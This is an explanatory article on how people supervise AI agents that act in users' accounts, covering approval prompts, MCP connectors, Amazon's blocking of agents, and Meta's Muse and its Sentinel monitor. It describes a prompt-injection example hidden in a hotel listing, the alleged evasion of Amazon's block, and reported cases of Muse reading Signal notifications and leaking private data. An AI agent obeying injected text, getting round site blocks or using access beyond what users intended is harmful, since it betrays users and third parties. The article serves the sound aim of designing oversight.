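# Human oversight of conversational AI agents that act on users' behalf

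## What a personal agent is and what supervising it involves

A personal agent is an AI system that takes requests in ordinary language and carries them out in the user's accounts, apps and websites. It can order goods, book travel, send messages and manage a calendar. Supervision, or oversight, covers everything a person does to direct, check, stop or correct the agent before, during and after its work.

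A personal agent looks much like a chatbot, since both take typed or spoken requests and answer in sentences. In the example that opens TWiT's *What Is an AI Agent?* (2026), a chatbot explains how to book a restaurant table and an agent books it. Both may use the same language model, but an agent adds software that carries out the instructions the model writes, sometimes with nobody watching. Meta's agent Muse, for example, runs on its own computer in the cloud and continues after the user closes the app. Mistakes are therefore more serious. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that an error in a conversation often remains only text, while the same error in live software can delete a file or make an unintended transfer.

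Voice assistants of the 2010s, such as the early Siri and Alexa, could also act, but only through commands that developers had written in advance, such as setting a timer, playing a song or calling a contact. The software matched the user's spoken words to one of these commands. A personal agent also has a limited set of tools, but the model decides which to use, in what order and what inputs to give them. Users cannot look up beforehand what the agent will do with a request, so they have to watch what it does.

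### The working loop

Suppose a user types: "Book me a hotel in York for the weekend of 15 May, put the stay in my calendar and write to Tom about it." The agent drafts a plan, then makes a tool call, which is one operation it asks outside software to perform, such as searching a website or sending an email. It reads the result, chooses the next step and goes round again until the job is done or it needs a decision from the user. The invented job might run like this:

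| Step | Action | Account or service | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the calendar for 14–16 May | Calendar | Nothing |
| 2 | Search for hotels and compare prices | Public web | Nothing |
| 3 | Fill in the guest's name, dates and room type | Booking site | An unsent form |
| 4 | Submit the reservation and pay | Booking site, payment card | Money and a contract |
| 5 | Read the confirmation email | Mailbox | Nothing |
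| 6 | Create the calendar entry | Calendar | A new entry |
| 7 | Look up Tom's address | Contacts | Nothing |
| 8 | Send the message | Mailbox | An email in Tom's inbox |

The agent uses five accounts to carry out a one-sentence request from the user. The payment, calendar entry and email all remain after the job is done, and the calendar entry is the only one the user can always undo on their own.

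Chen and colleagues write the agent's choice at each step as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), a rule that picks the next action aₜ from four inputs. The goal g is the room, the calendar entry and the email. The constraints c are the dates and any price limit. The observation oₜ is what the last step returned, such as a page of hotels, and hₜ is the agent's running record of the job. The user supplies g and c, but strangers write much of oₜ, which matters for security.

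The model never operates the user's accounts directly. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a loop in which the model returns a written request, such as a click at a certain point, and the developer's program carries it out and sends back the result. The loop repeats until a reply contains no request or the program reaches a preset number of rounds. Google documents a similar loop, and OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the surrounding program as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". Most supervision depends on the program receiving each action as a request before it happens, because the program can then hold the request until a person decides whether to allow it.

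A single gap can cover several actions, though. Claude may put several actions into one reply (click, type, take a screenshot). Because one reply can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to check before each action. OpenAI recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs, so that a single call can combine many actions with loops and conditions. A user who approves such a call for the hotel job might approve steps 3 and 4 together without seeing the filled-in form.

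The loop also normally ends when the model itself judges that the work is finished. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking, so the agent could write to Tom about a room even though the payment for it had failed. OpenAI advises developers to check the saved result before the agent reports success.

### Connectors and screen operation

An agent acts either through a connector or by operating a service's screen. A connector is a link that lets the agent use a service, such as a mailbox, without going through the screen. To create a calendar entry through a connector, the agent sends a title, a start time and an end time, and the calendar service returns a confirmation or an error.

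Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and, according to WorkOS's *Everything your team needs to know about MCP in 2026*, handed to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. A service that supports MCP runs a server, which gives the agent's software a list of available tools with each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The software can then call a tool by supplying those inputs. Under the version that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July, a server can also respond to a call by requesting something from the user, such as a confirmation, before completing it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 MCP servers in the company's connectors directory, with millions of daily users. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends but does not require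 that there always be a human "with the ability to deny tool invocations". It does not prescribe how to involve the user, so the arrangement depends on each product.

If a hotel's website has no connector, the agent can operate the screen. The program takes a screenshot, the model specifies where to click or what to type, and the program does it and takes a new screenshot to show the result. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API, and the Files* explains that this works in applications that weren't built for automation. A newer browser tool also lets the model read the structure of a page. Screen control is still the fallback, and in its coding product Anthropic has Claude try an MCP server first and full screen control last, as "the broadest and slowest" method.

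A supervisor can learn more from a connector call than from a click. A connector call that sends an email contains the recipient and the text, so a prompt can show the user both beforehand. A click arrives as a pair of coordinates, 512 and 742 in one of Anthropic's examples, which are meaningless to a person without an image of the screen. Chen and colleagues add that a small error in position can make a click hit the wrong button, and that the page can change during a short delay. They also point out that a higher-level call is often easier to audit but usually carries more authority. A stray click on the booking site might select the wrong room, whereas one mistaken call to the mailbox could write to every contact at once.

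### Overreach and prompt injection

An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user's request called for, which can happen without an attacker. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that is supposed to download one invoice from a customer portal but reads the task too broadly and exports extra files. In the hotel example, the agent might buy train tickets to York because it assumes the user will need them.

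Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In the notation above, the agent treats part of the observation oₜ as if it were the goal g. A hotel listing could contain an instruction, invisible to human readers, for any AI agent to forward the guest's recent emails to a certain address. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company has trained the model to resist such commands and runs classifiers, programs that scan screenshots and other results for suspicious text, but it tells developers to keep their other precautions in place. TWiT explains that the attack targets agents that can read the web, see private data and send things out, all of which the hotel job requires.

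An agent can also pursue the right goal and still produce the wrong outcome if circumstances change between its decision and its action. The price of the room may rise after the agent reads the page but before it clicks. Chen and colleagues class this separately, as "environmental misbinding", because it has different remedies. Narrower tasks and more confirmation help prevent overreach, separating the user's words from retrieved text helps prevent injection, and a second check just before the action can catch a page that has changed.

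### Where a person can intervene

Keeping a human in the loop is one of several forms of supervision, in which the agent cannot take certain steps until a person has decided on them. Chen and colleagues identify five mechanisms that recur as the most practical while an agent is running, and all five can be used on the hotel job.

- Plan preview comes before anything consequential. The agent shows what it intends to do, and the user notices that it means to check in on Saturday instead of Friday, at a point where the correction costs nothing.
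- Step confirmation holds one action back, usually with an approval prompt, a message that asks the user to allow or refuse it. Chen and colleagues reserve it for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside ordinary scope. Here that means the payment and the email to Tom.
- Interruption, pause and takeover are available throughout. In a takeover the user operates the browser or app directly while the agent waits, perhaps to type in a card's security code. OpenAI offers developers a demonstration on a fictional reservation, in which the user can watch the browser, take control, give it back or stop the run.
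- Action explanation gives the reason for a step. If the agent reports that it chose a hotel for its free parking, a user who is coming by train can see that the choice rests on a wrong assumption.
- A preference for reversible actions is a matter of design more than of anything the user does at the time. The agent picks a rate with free cancellation and leaves the email as a draft, and a late correction still works.

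Chen and colleagues drew this list from published systems and benchmarks and did not run a trial. The list shows where designers have put controls, but not whether the people using those controls catch mistakes. They also tie the amount of oversight to the stakes, so ordinary browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards, while payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and outside messages each need an explicit rule.

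Even a well-placed confirmation covers only what was on the screen when the user gave it. OpenAI's sample code for developers checks a click against the page twice, once at approval and again immediately before clicking, because the page may have changed in between. An agent booking a hotel should likewise check the price again just before it books.

The user can also supervise the agent before it starts, by deciding which accounts to connect. If the request includes Tom's address, for example, the agent doesn't need to open the contacts. The user can also set a standing rule, a decision made in advance (allow, ask or never) that covers a whole kind of action, such as "always ask before paying". In a longer task, a checkpoint makes the agent pause so that the user can check the work so far, for instance when it has shortlisted three hotels but not yet reserved one. Afterwards, the user can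 compare the confirmation with the calendar entry, read the log of what the agent did, and cancel the room if something is wrong.

Supervising every step at every opportunity would defeat the purpose of delegating. A prompt before each action in the table would interrupt the user eight times for one weekend trip. People who see many prompts also tend to approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Some products therefore give part of the reviewing to an automated reviewer, which is software, often a second AI model, that allows an agent's actions, blocks them or refers them to the user.

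### The 1997 debate over direct control and delegation

People were debating whether to operate software themselves or delegate tasks to it before language models existed. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued about this at two conferences in early 1997, and a magazine published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997). Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect at once, and proceed by quick, small, reversible actions. His main concern was responsibility. He argued that users will take responsibility for what they do with a system if they understand the display and can predict what the system will do, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents undermines this. He wanted agent designers to show users what was happening "so that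 they can monitor and supervise", and complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervision as a topic.

Maes thought delegation was unavoidable because networks were growing more complex, users were less trained, and each of them had more to keep track of. Her laboratory's Kasbah system already let a person set limits and leave the selling to software. A seller could ask $12 for a second-hand CD, accept no less than $9, and set a deadline of two months. But she had chosen tasks where mistakes did little harm, because she expected it to be very hard to build agents that were always right, and a mistake is more serious with a prepaid hotel room than with a used CD. (Two years later, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed that software decide whether to act or ask by weighing the expected benefits and drawbacks.) By the end, Maes and Shneiderman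 were closer than the title suggests. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software beneath an interface that stayed predictable, and Maes held that users "must never feel out of control" and must be able to bypass the agent. She also did not expect agents to replace application screens. As she described it, an agent uses an application much as a person does, and people still need a good interface for the things they would rather do themselves.

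## Whether agents will replace standalone apps

People who predict the end of apps can mean different things. Some expect people to stop opening apps for routine errands, others expect apps to survive as services behind an agent, and a few expect app companies to disappear. People could easily stop opening apps while the companies prosper. For example, someone who books a weekend in York through an agent might never look at the booking site again, but the site would still sell the room and keep its commission.

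### Who predicts what

In *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) predicts that people will no longer use computers because AI will do it for them, and writes that the interface designed once for everybody "is dead". He reasons that people open an app only to get a job done. In 2013 he used the same idea to defend apps against Facebook's new phone interface, which put friends' photos and messages first. He had 151 apps on his home screens for 80 different jobs, and he objected that the interface made those jobs harder. That objection doesn't apply to an agent that does the jobs itself. Still, his phone now holds 689 apps, most of which he rarely opens but keeps in case he needs them again, so habits can change a good deal before the apps go away.

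Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has predicted that billions of people will have a personal agent within five years, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. This claim is weaker than Thompson's, because someone can have an agent and still use apps.

Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, expects apps to survive in a different form. *AI Agents at the App Store Gates* (Parekh, 2026) relays an interview in which he argued that agents need to become apps, apps need to become agents, and all of them must work together through standards such as MCP. He thinks this requires a new platform from Apple, Google or somebody else, and until one exists he expects ordinary apps with agents inside them. Nick Turley of OpenAI also wants other companies' apps to continue, but inside ChatGPT, which he told Axios could become "the sort of operating system" that others build into (*OpenAI's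 push to make ChatGPT the new OS*, 2025). The two men disagree about who would control the relationship with customers. The Information reported that Chesky said Airbnb would have to be "almost self-contained" within ChatGPT.

The prediction that app companies will disappear comes mainly from investors. *AI is killing the app economy and building its successor*, by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), quotes a text she received from one venture capitalist: "Apps and SaaS dead". (SaaS is software that customers rent by subscription.) The reasoning is that the most lucrative new business is building skills and workflows on top of AI models. Olson's main evidence comes from Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises new companies. A spokeswoman told her that only eight of the 195 startups in its spring batch had a native mobile app as their main product, while at least one in six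 companies this year were building tools that manage how an AI model carries out tasks.

The history of those figures weakens the argument. The share of app startups at Y Combinator was around 15% in 2013, 8% by 2016 and about 4% between 2019 and 2022, so most of the fall came before personal agents existed. Eight out of 195 is also about 4%, which is higher than the average of 0.5% to 1% that Olson gives for the last three years. In any case, founders' choices indicate what investors will fund, and established companies can do well in a field that investors have left. The Next Web's *Airbnb’s CEO says nobody builds AI for normal people* reports that Airbnb took in $3.6 billion in a recent quarter, 17% more than a year before, with bookings up 10%. This is only one company's quarter, but such growth would be surprising in an industry that was already dying.

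### Three routes to a service

How far agents can replace apps depends partly on how they access the services behind those apps. An agent can operate a service's on-screen interface, use a connector or, since late 2025, use a mini-app, which is a small version of the service that runs inside the chat window. Each route requires something different from the service's owner.

Operating the screen requires the least from the owner, who needs only a working website and may not know that an agent is using it. The Assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, works this way on the user's own computer and sends its screenshots to Perplexity's servers, according to a court decision quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud instead. In principle, an agent can use any shop, hotel or calendar with a website this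 way, but the owner can block it at any time, and it may work badly. Chesky told his interviewer that he had tried to book Airbnbs through Muse and through Instinct, a startup's agent, and that neither worked very well. He said hotels went only a little better. He has an interest in keeping customers in Airbnb's own app, but his complaint fits the errors with clicks and changing pages that Chen and colleagues describe.

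A connector works only if the owner publishes the operations that an agent may call. Connectors suit scheduling best, because a calendar entry is short and the user rarely needs to compare several. Ordering and booking are more complicated. A hotel site might let agents search for rooms but not pay, so the agent would have to use the site's payment page on screen or hand the job back to the user.

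A mini-app takes the most work from the owner, who must build it to the chat company's rules and submit it for review, but it lets the owner decide what the customer sees. When OpenAI opened an app directory in December 2025, users could order groceries through DoorDash without leaving the conversation (Small, 2025, *OpenAI Just Opened a App Store for ChatGPT*). Booking travel is harder, and not every company has taken part. *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app* (Lung, 2025) reported that the owners of Booking.com and Expedia had joined ChatGPT while Airbnb stayed out. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company verifies users' identities in several steps and that he did not think OpenAI's tools were ready for such a service.

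| Route | What the owner must do | Ordering goods | Booking travel | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the screen | Run a website and tolerate agents on it | Fails if the shop blocks agents | Fails at blocks and identity checks, and on complicated pages | Works, but slowly for a small change |
| Connector | Publish a list of operations | Fails if the owner offers search without payment | Fails for any step the owner leaves out, such as a change of dates | Works well if the user grants access |
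| Mini-app in the chat | Build and maintain a version for each chat product | Works for simple orders, with the owner's own screens | Fails if the owner stays away or limits the functions | Adds little to a connector |

The user may not be able to tell which route an agent is taking. OpenAI renamed its connectors "apps" too in December 2025, according to a report that Ammon News republished, so an "app" in ChatGPT may be a panel with buttons and pictures or a link that only fetches files. The York job would probably mix the routes, with a screen or mini-app for the hotel and connectors for the calendar and the email to Tom.

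### Evidence of use in 2026

The predictions are about the share of errands that people hand to an agent, but few of the available figures measure this. Adobe Analytics, which tracks visits to US retail sites, found that traffic from AI services rose 393% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Those visits were about 42% more likely to lead to a purchase than visits from elsewhere, whereas a year earlier they were about 38% less likely. This is good evidence that people find products through AI. It is also evidence that people still use shop pages, because such a visit usually begins when a person follows a link from a chatbot to the shop's own page.

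China may be further along. The payment company Alipay reported more than 120 million transactions in one week through its AI payment service, and Alibaba's assistant Qwen lets people order food and drinks without leaving the conversation. Alipay's count does not show how much of the choosing the AI did. In this case, one business group runs the assistant, the shop and the payment service, so it has no reason to block its own agent, whereas an American agent has to deal with shops that belong to its maker's competitors.

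Interest in OpenClaw, a widely discussed agent that people install themselves, has dropped. In March 2026, the writer John Battelle's *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?* (2026) described it as the mascot of a boom that had put agents everywhere. By the end of August, visits to its page on the code-sharing site GitHub had fallen from a peak of about 28.8 million to under 10 million, according to *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜. Weekly downloads had passed 1.5 million in mid-March and then fallen back to their level before the craze. These numbers exaggerate the decline in use. OpenClaw had been releasing a new version every two days or so, and then released no stable version for almost seven weeks, which by itself would reduce downloads. Some enthusiasts had also moved to a rival, Hermes Agent, which was gaining nearly 9,000 GitHub "stars" (a kind of bookmark) a week, against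 about 800 for OpenClaw. Installing the early versions took command-line skills that most people lack, so neither the peak nor the fall is good evidence of the general public's interest in agents.

Mini-apps got off to a slow start. Six months after their launch, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 300 integrations, but they were hard to find and partner companies had held back some functions. In September, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT, with 1.2 billion weekly users, would suggest apps during conversations, and that its new Dots agents could reach more than 4,000 apps. Parekh calls this the company's fourth try at an app store; the first was custom chatbots in 2023. OpenAI still has no billing or revenue-sharing system like those of Apple and Google.

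Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 as an agent that could book travel and buy things online, but twelve days later it lost access to the country's largest online shop. A purchase by an agent was still newsworthy in November, when TechRadar's *This is possibly the last Black Friday as we know it* reported, as a first for Britain, that an AI agent had paid for nine pizzas straight from a bank account. This evidence suggests that AI has become a common way to find products, but it is much less clear that ordinary people outside China have begun to let it buy things for them.

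### Amazon and other owners who block agents

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon told Constantin's sources it began blocking Meta's agent Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to take Amazon out of the product. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated the shop's conditions of use. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of the shop. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

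Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet on 19 August 2025, and alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In October, Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity of refusing "to operate transparently" in a *Demand to Cease and Desist*. Amazon sued in November. Its main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids access to a computer without authorisation.

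On 9 March 2026, a district court sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to stop its AI agent, the Assistant, from accessing Amazon while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even where customers had given theirs. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order within days and threw it out on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, by the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026), explains that the court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as applying to a person who accesses a computer. The court held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person" and that the customer is the person using it, so Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary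 people criminals for using agents.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360 reported in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. After that filing, no court order kept Comet out of Amazon's shop, but Amazon could still win on other grounds because the August decision covered only a preliminary order and one meaning of "access". The judges added in a footnote that Amazon remained free to regulate access through its terms of service.

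Amazon's spokeswoman compared agents to food delivery apps, which take orders on behalf of restaurants and, in her view, should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The digital rights group EFF argued to the court that Comet is more like any other browser because users operate it. The browser analogy seems to fit Comet better, since Comet runs on the customer's computer and acts in the customer's account. It fits Muse less well, because Muse's browser runs on Meta's machines. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that customers reached Amazon through their own computers, so Meta cannot count on the same result.

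Under the ruling, if the customer is the one who accesses the shop, the customer may also be the one breaking its rules. The law professor Eric Goldman, who commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users, and warns that people may run into legal trouble if they don't check every service's terms first. Losing an account is a more immediate risk. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that the restaurant booking service Resy has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

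### Advertising, browsing and speed

Owners also block agents because they stand to lose money. A person who visits an online shop sees its advertisements and other products, but someone whose agent goes straight to the right item does not. The Information gave this as a reason why owners of some consumer apps might see mini-apps as a threat, and Amazon's complaint that its personalisation is bypassed suggests a similar concern. JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking* notes that Perplexity calls Amazon's lawsuit an "exclusionary tactic" to protect Amazon's own AI products. Law360 summarised an argument from the case that Amazon wants to be able to "bombard" users with ads.

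The loss would affect some businesses more than others. A hotel site that earns its money from commission is paid for the York booking whether or not a person looked at the page, but a shop that sells advertising space needs people to see the ads. New forms of payment might make up the difference, but an investor told Olson that it is still unclear how to make money from agents' skills and workflows.

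Advertising could also move into the agent. Battelle argued in 2024 that agents that book travel or manage calendars "simply will not work" if they depend on the business models of today's large technology companies. Muse carries no advertising, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told Axios that the company was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. If Meta took a commission from some hotels and not from others, users would have good reason to ask why Muse picked a particular hotel. On a booking site, they can at least see the other hotels listed.

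Another obstacle is that people often like to browse. In *Amazon's fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) asks whether shoppers want agents at all. Looking at photographs of hotels is part of the pleasure of planning a weekend, and many people don't know what they want until they have seen what there is. Even Turley told Axios that spending all one's time in a chatbot would be dystopian, and Chesky wants agents to have much richer interfaces than a chat. Mini-apps could help, since they can put pictures and buttons into the conversation. Users can also delegate only part of the job, such as having the agent pick three hotels for them to look at. Neither option helps much with people who enjoy wandering through a shop, but Thompson's prediction is most plausible for errands that nobody enjoys.

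Some tasks are faster on a screen. To move the York entry in the calendar by a day, the user can drag it across, see the result at once and drag it back if it is wrong. Typing a request and checking what the agent did will usually take longer. This is Shneiderman's old case for direct manipulation, and better models do little to weaken it, because the user still spends time describing the change and checking the result. The agent has the advantage when a job involves several services, as the York job does, and the user would otherwise have to copy dates and names between them. So agents will probably take over errands that involve several apps well before they take over quick changes within one.

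Agents also reach most people as apps. Muse is available as an iPhone and Android app, on a website, and inside WhatsApp. The few apps Thompson uses constantly have hardly changed over the years, except that they now include ChatGPT and Claude. Apple and Google therefore still control much of the software that agents run on, which may be why OpenAI is working on a phone with its own operating system, as Parekh reports. AI has also made apps easier to write, and new releases in Apple's App Store rose by about 80% earlier in 2026, according to Olson. Many of these apps may never find users, but developers evidently don't think apps are obsolete.

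### What happens to the checks in an app's screens

Ordinary apps already contain a good deal of supervision, though it isn't usually called that. Before paying for a hotel room, a customer normally has to confirm a page that lists the dates, room, price and terms, and online shops have a similar checkout page. These pages exist to complete a sale, and some push extras the customer never asked for, but they also give people a chance to notice mistakes. That chance matters more when an agent has filled in the details, because the page may be the first place where the customer can see a misunderstanding.

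| What a booking page shows before payment | Mistake the user could notice in the York job | What an agent would need to show instead |
|---|---|---|
| Check-in and check-out dates | The agent booked Saturday to Monday | The dates with the days of the week |
| Hotel name, address and map | The hotel is in another town, or far from the centre | The location, with a link to the hotel's page |
| Room type and number of guests | A single room for two people | The room and guests as the site recorded them |
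| Total price, with taxes and extras | Breakfast and insurance that nobody requested | The full total and each added item |
| Cancellation terms | A cheaper rate that the hotel will not refund | The last date for free cancellation |
| Guest's name and email address | A confirmation that goes to an old address | The details the agent entered |

How many of these checks remain depends on the route. An agent that operates the screen still loads the basket and the checkout page, and Muse lets its user watch the browser. But the user may have closed the app by then, so the page may load without anyone seeing it. A connector skips the page, and while the booking service will reject an impossible date, it will accept another day when the user meant Friday. A mini-app can keep the most checks, because the owner can put its own basket and payment button into the chat.

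An agent that skips the pages therefore needs a substitute for them. A message such as "I found a nice hotel, shall I book it?" is a poor one because it leaves out nearly everything in the table. The details should come from the booking service's own record, since an agent that has misread the dates will repeat the mistake in its summary. The agent should ask for confirmation at the point where a checkout page would appear, after the choice is complete and before any money moves, because that is the last point at which corrections are free.

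Some of the checks protect people other than the customer. Airbnb's identity steps are a nuisance to someone who wants a room quickly, but they also let a host know who is coming to stay, and a user can't give the host that assurance by approving an agent's booking. App owners therefore have a reason to refuse agents that is unrelated to advertising. The agent also has a reason to stop at such a step and let the user complete it personally, even if the user has already approved the hotel, dates and price.

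## How current products keep the user in control

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all build approval prompts into their agents, so a user who delegates the York booking usually gets some substitute for the checkout page. The products differ in what triggers an approval prompt. It may be the model, which its maker has trained to check before important steps, or separate software that holds the action back regardless of the model's output. Separate software is safer in one respect, because a model that has misread the request or been manipulated by a prompt injection may not trigger an approval prompt.

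Meta uses both methods. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta designed its October agent models to ask for clarification and check with users before important actions. Meta still recommends that a human confirm anything irreversible. It has also added a second program to its own agent, Muse, to enforce the checks.

### How Muse works

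Each Muse user gets a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud. It runs Linux, has its own browser, and stores the user's files along with data from any connected services. Meta isolates the machines so that one user's agent cannot reach another's. Some data has to leave the machine to run the language model and to give Meta technical information about how the product is working.

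Inside the machine, Meta keeps the agent apart from the software that guards it. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse works in an isolated "runtime cell" with its own files and a restricted network connection. Muse can have administrator rights within the cell, but not on the rest of the machine. This separation matters because Muse can write its own tools, build its own connectors and edit itself. If the rule "ask before paying" were in a file that Muse could change, a hidden instruction on a hotel's page might cause Muse to delete it. Sheasha says that Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. Outside the cell, other models and classifiers check what passes to and from the main language model for signs of prompt injection and other threats.

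Muse can log in with the user's passwords without seeing them, even when the user has typed them into Muse's browser. Anthropic's *Security and data* describes a similar arrangement in Claude Tag, a different product from the Claude app. The agent sends its request without a password. At the edge of the agent's closed-off area, a go-between program checks where the request is going, fetches the matching password from a separate store and adds it. The program sends each password only to the sites named when it was saved, so a web page cannot trick the agent into revealing it.

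Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payment company Stripe that creates a single-use card number. A dishonest website that kept the number couldn't charge the card again. Neither single-use numbers nor hiding passwords from the agent prevents mistaken purchases, because the agent can still log in with a password it cannot see and book the wrong weekend.

The main safeguard against bad actions is Sentinel, a separate agent that runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but outside Muse's control. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. To email Tom, for example, Muse drafts the message inside its cell and asks to send it. Sentinel checks the request against the user's permissions. Since Meta counts sending an email as a sensitive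 action, Sentinel should then hold the message until the user answers.

Users can let Muse read their mail but not send any, and Axios reported that they can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. A user could therefore authorise the payment for the York hotel and no other purchase. To limit approval fatigue, Muse goes ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised and asks about more sensitive ones.

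A separate program can easily detect that Muse is about to pay a hotel. It would probably have more trouble detecting that Muse was booking a Saturday arrival when the user wanted Friday, since both bookings are payments to a hotel the user asked for. The user has to catch that mistake. In its launch statement, Meta promises a prompt before purchases but does not say whether the prompt shows the dates.

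Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" and expects the safeguards to make them rarer and less harmful. Meta also pays outsiders who find weaknesses, up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user and up to $300,000 for the most serious reports.

### What Meta's employees reported

Meta's staff began using Muse in early 2026, and Sheasha admits that letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". Problems continued after the September launch. For the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions Muse had taken. Many of the posts came from a group where employees report problems to the team that builds the agent.

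Several employees had received messages that seemed meant for other people. Muse wrote to them about childcare and career advice they hadn't requested and products they hadn't ordered. One man used Muse to get weather and tide updates for fishing. In early November, it added the balances of two bank accounts to its usual message, although he had never discussed banking with it or connected an account. He feared he was seeing a stranger's finances.

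Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told Reuters that many of these messages were hallucinations and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. If they were invented, Meta's isolation of each user's machine may have worked as designed. Either way, an approval prompt would not have helped the employee, because Muse had given him false or private information without trying to do anything in his accounts.

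Another employee's post describes a more troubling problem with the permission system. Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had not connected to Muse. A colleague replied that he had discovered, after a similar surprise, that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones. Signal encrypts messages as they travel between phones, but once a phone displays a message in a notification, any software with access to notifications can read it.

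Reuters then tried to reproduce this with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from notifications instead of using Meta's own connector tool. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots together with accessibility settings, which Apple provides for people with disabilities. In both cases it relied on permissions the user had granted during setup.

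The testers asked for the messages, so their results do not show how often Muse looks at such things unprompted. They do show that Muse really had access to them, which makes this report much stronger than the one about bank balances. Two dozen posts are weak evidence of how common any of these problems are in an app with more than 10 million downloads. Roberts called the problems "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

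Meta's statement is not much comfort, though it may be literally true. A person who allows access to notifications during setup probably expects the agent to see reminders and delivery updates, not private conversations from an app they never connected. Sentinel does not obviously solve this, since the launch statement describes it as a guard on what Muse sends to the internet, and these messages came in from the user's own devices. Pogorelec reports that Meta's newer agent models can try other approaches when they run into difficulty. That is useful when a booking page won't load, but an agent that does this might also try to work around a missing connector.

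Phone and computer makers have to provide some of the remedy. In the week of the Reuters report, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over how agents use their data, after a columnist at Inc. magazine accused Muse of reading private chats on his Mac. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays a Guardian report that Muse also gave a seller's address to a buyer without the seller's approval. Muse reached Britain on 24 November, six days after the Reuters article. KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026) notes that the data protection regulator issued advice for users the same day.

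### A walkthrough of five agents

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a University of Washington study, surveys 21 proposed permission systems and compares how five existing agents ask for permission. The agents, tested in late May and early June 2026, were the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, two desktop agents (Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex), and ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the model controls a remote browser. The study did not include Muse, which was not yet a public product.

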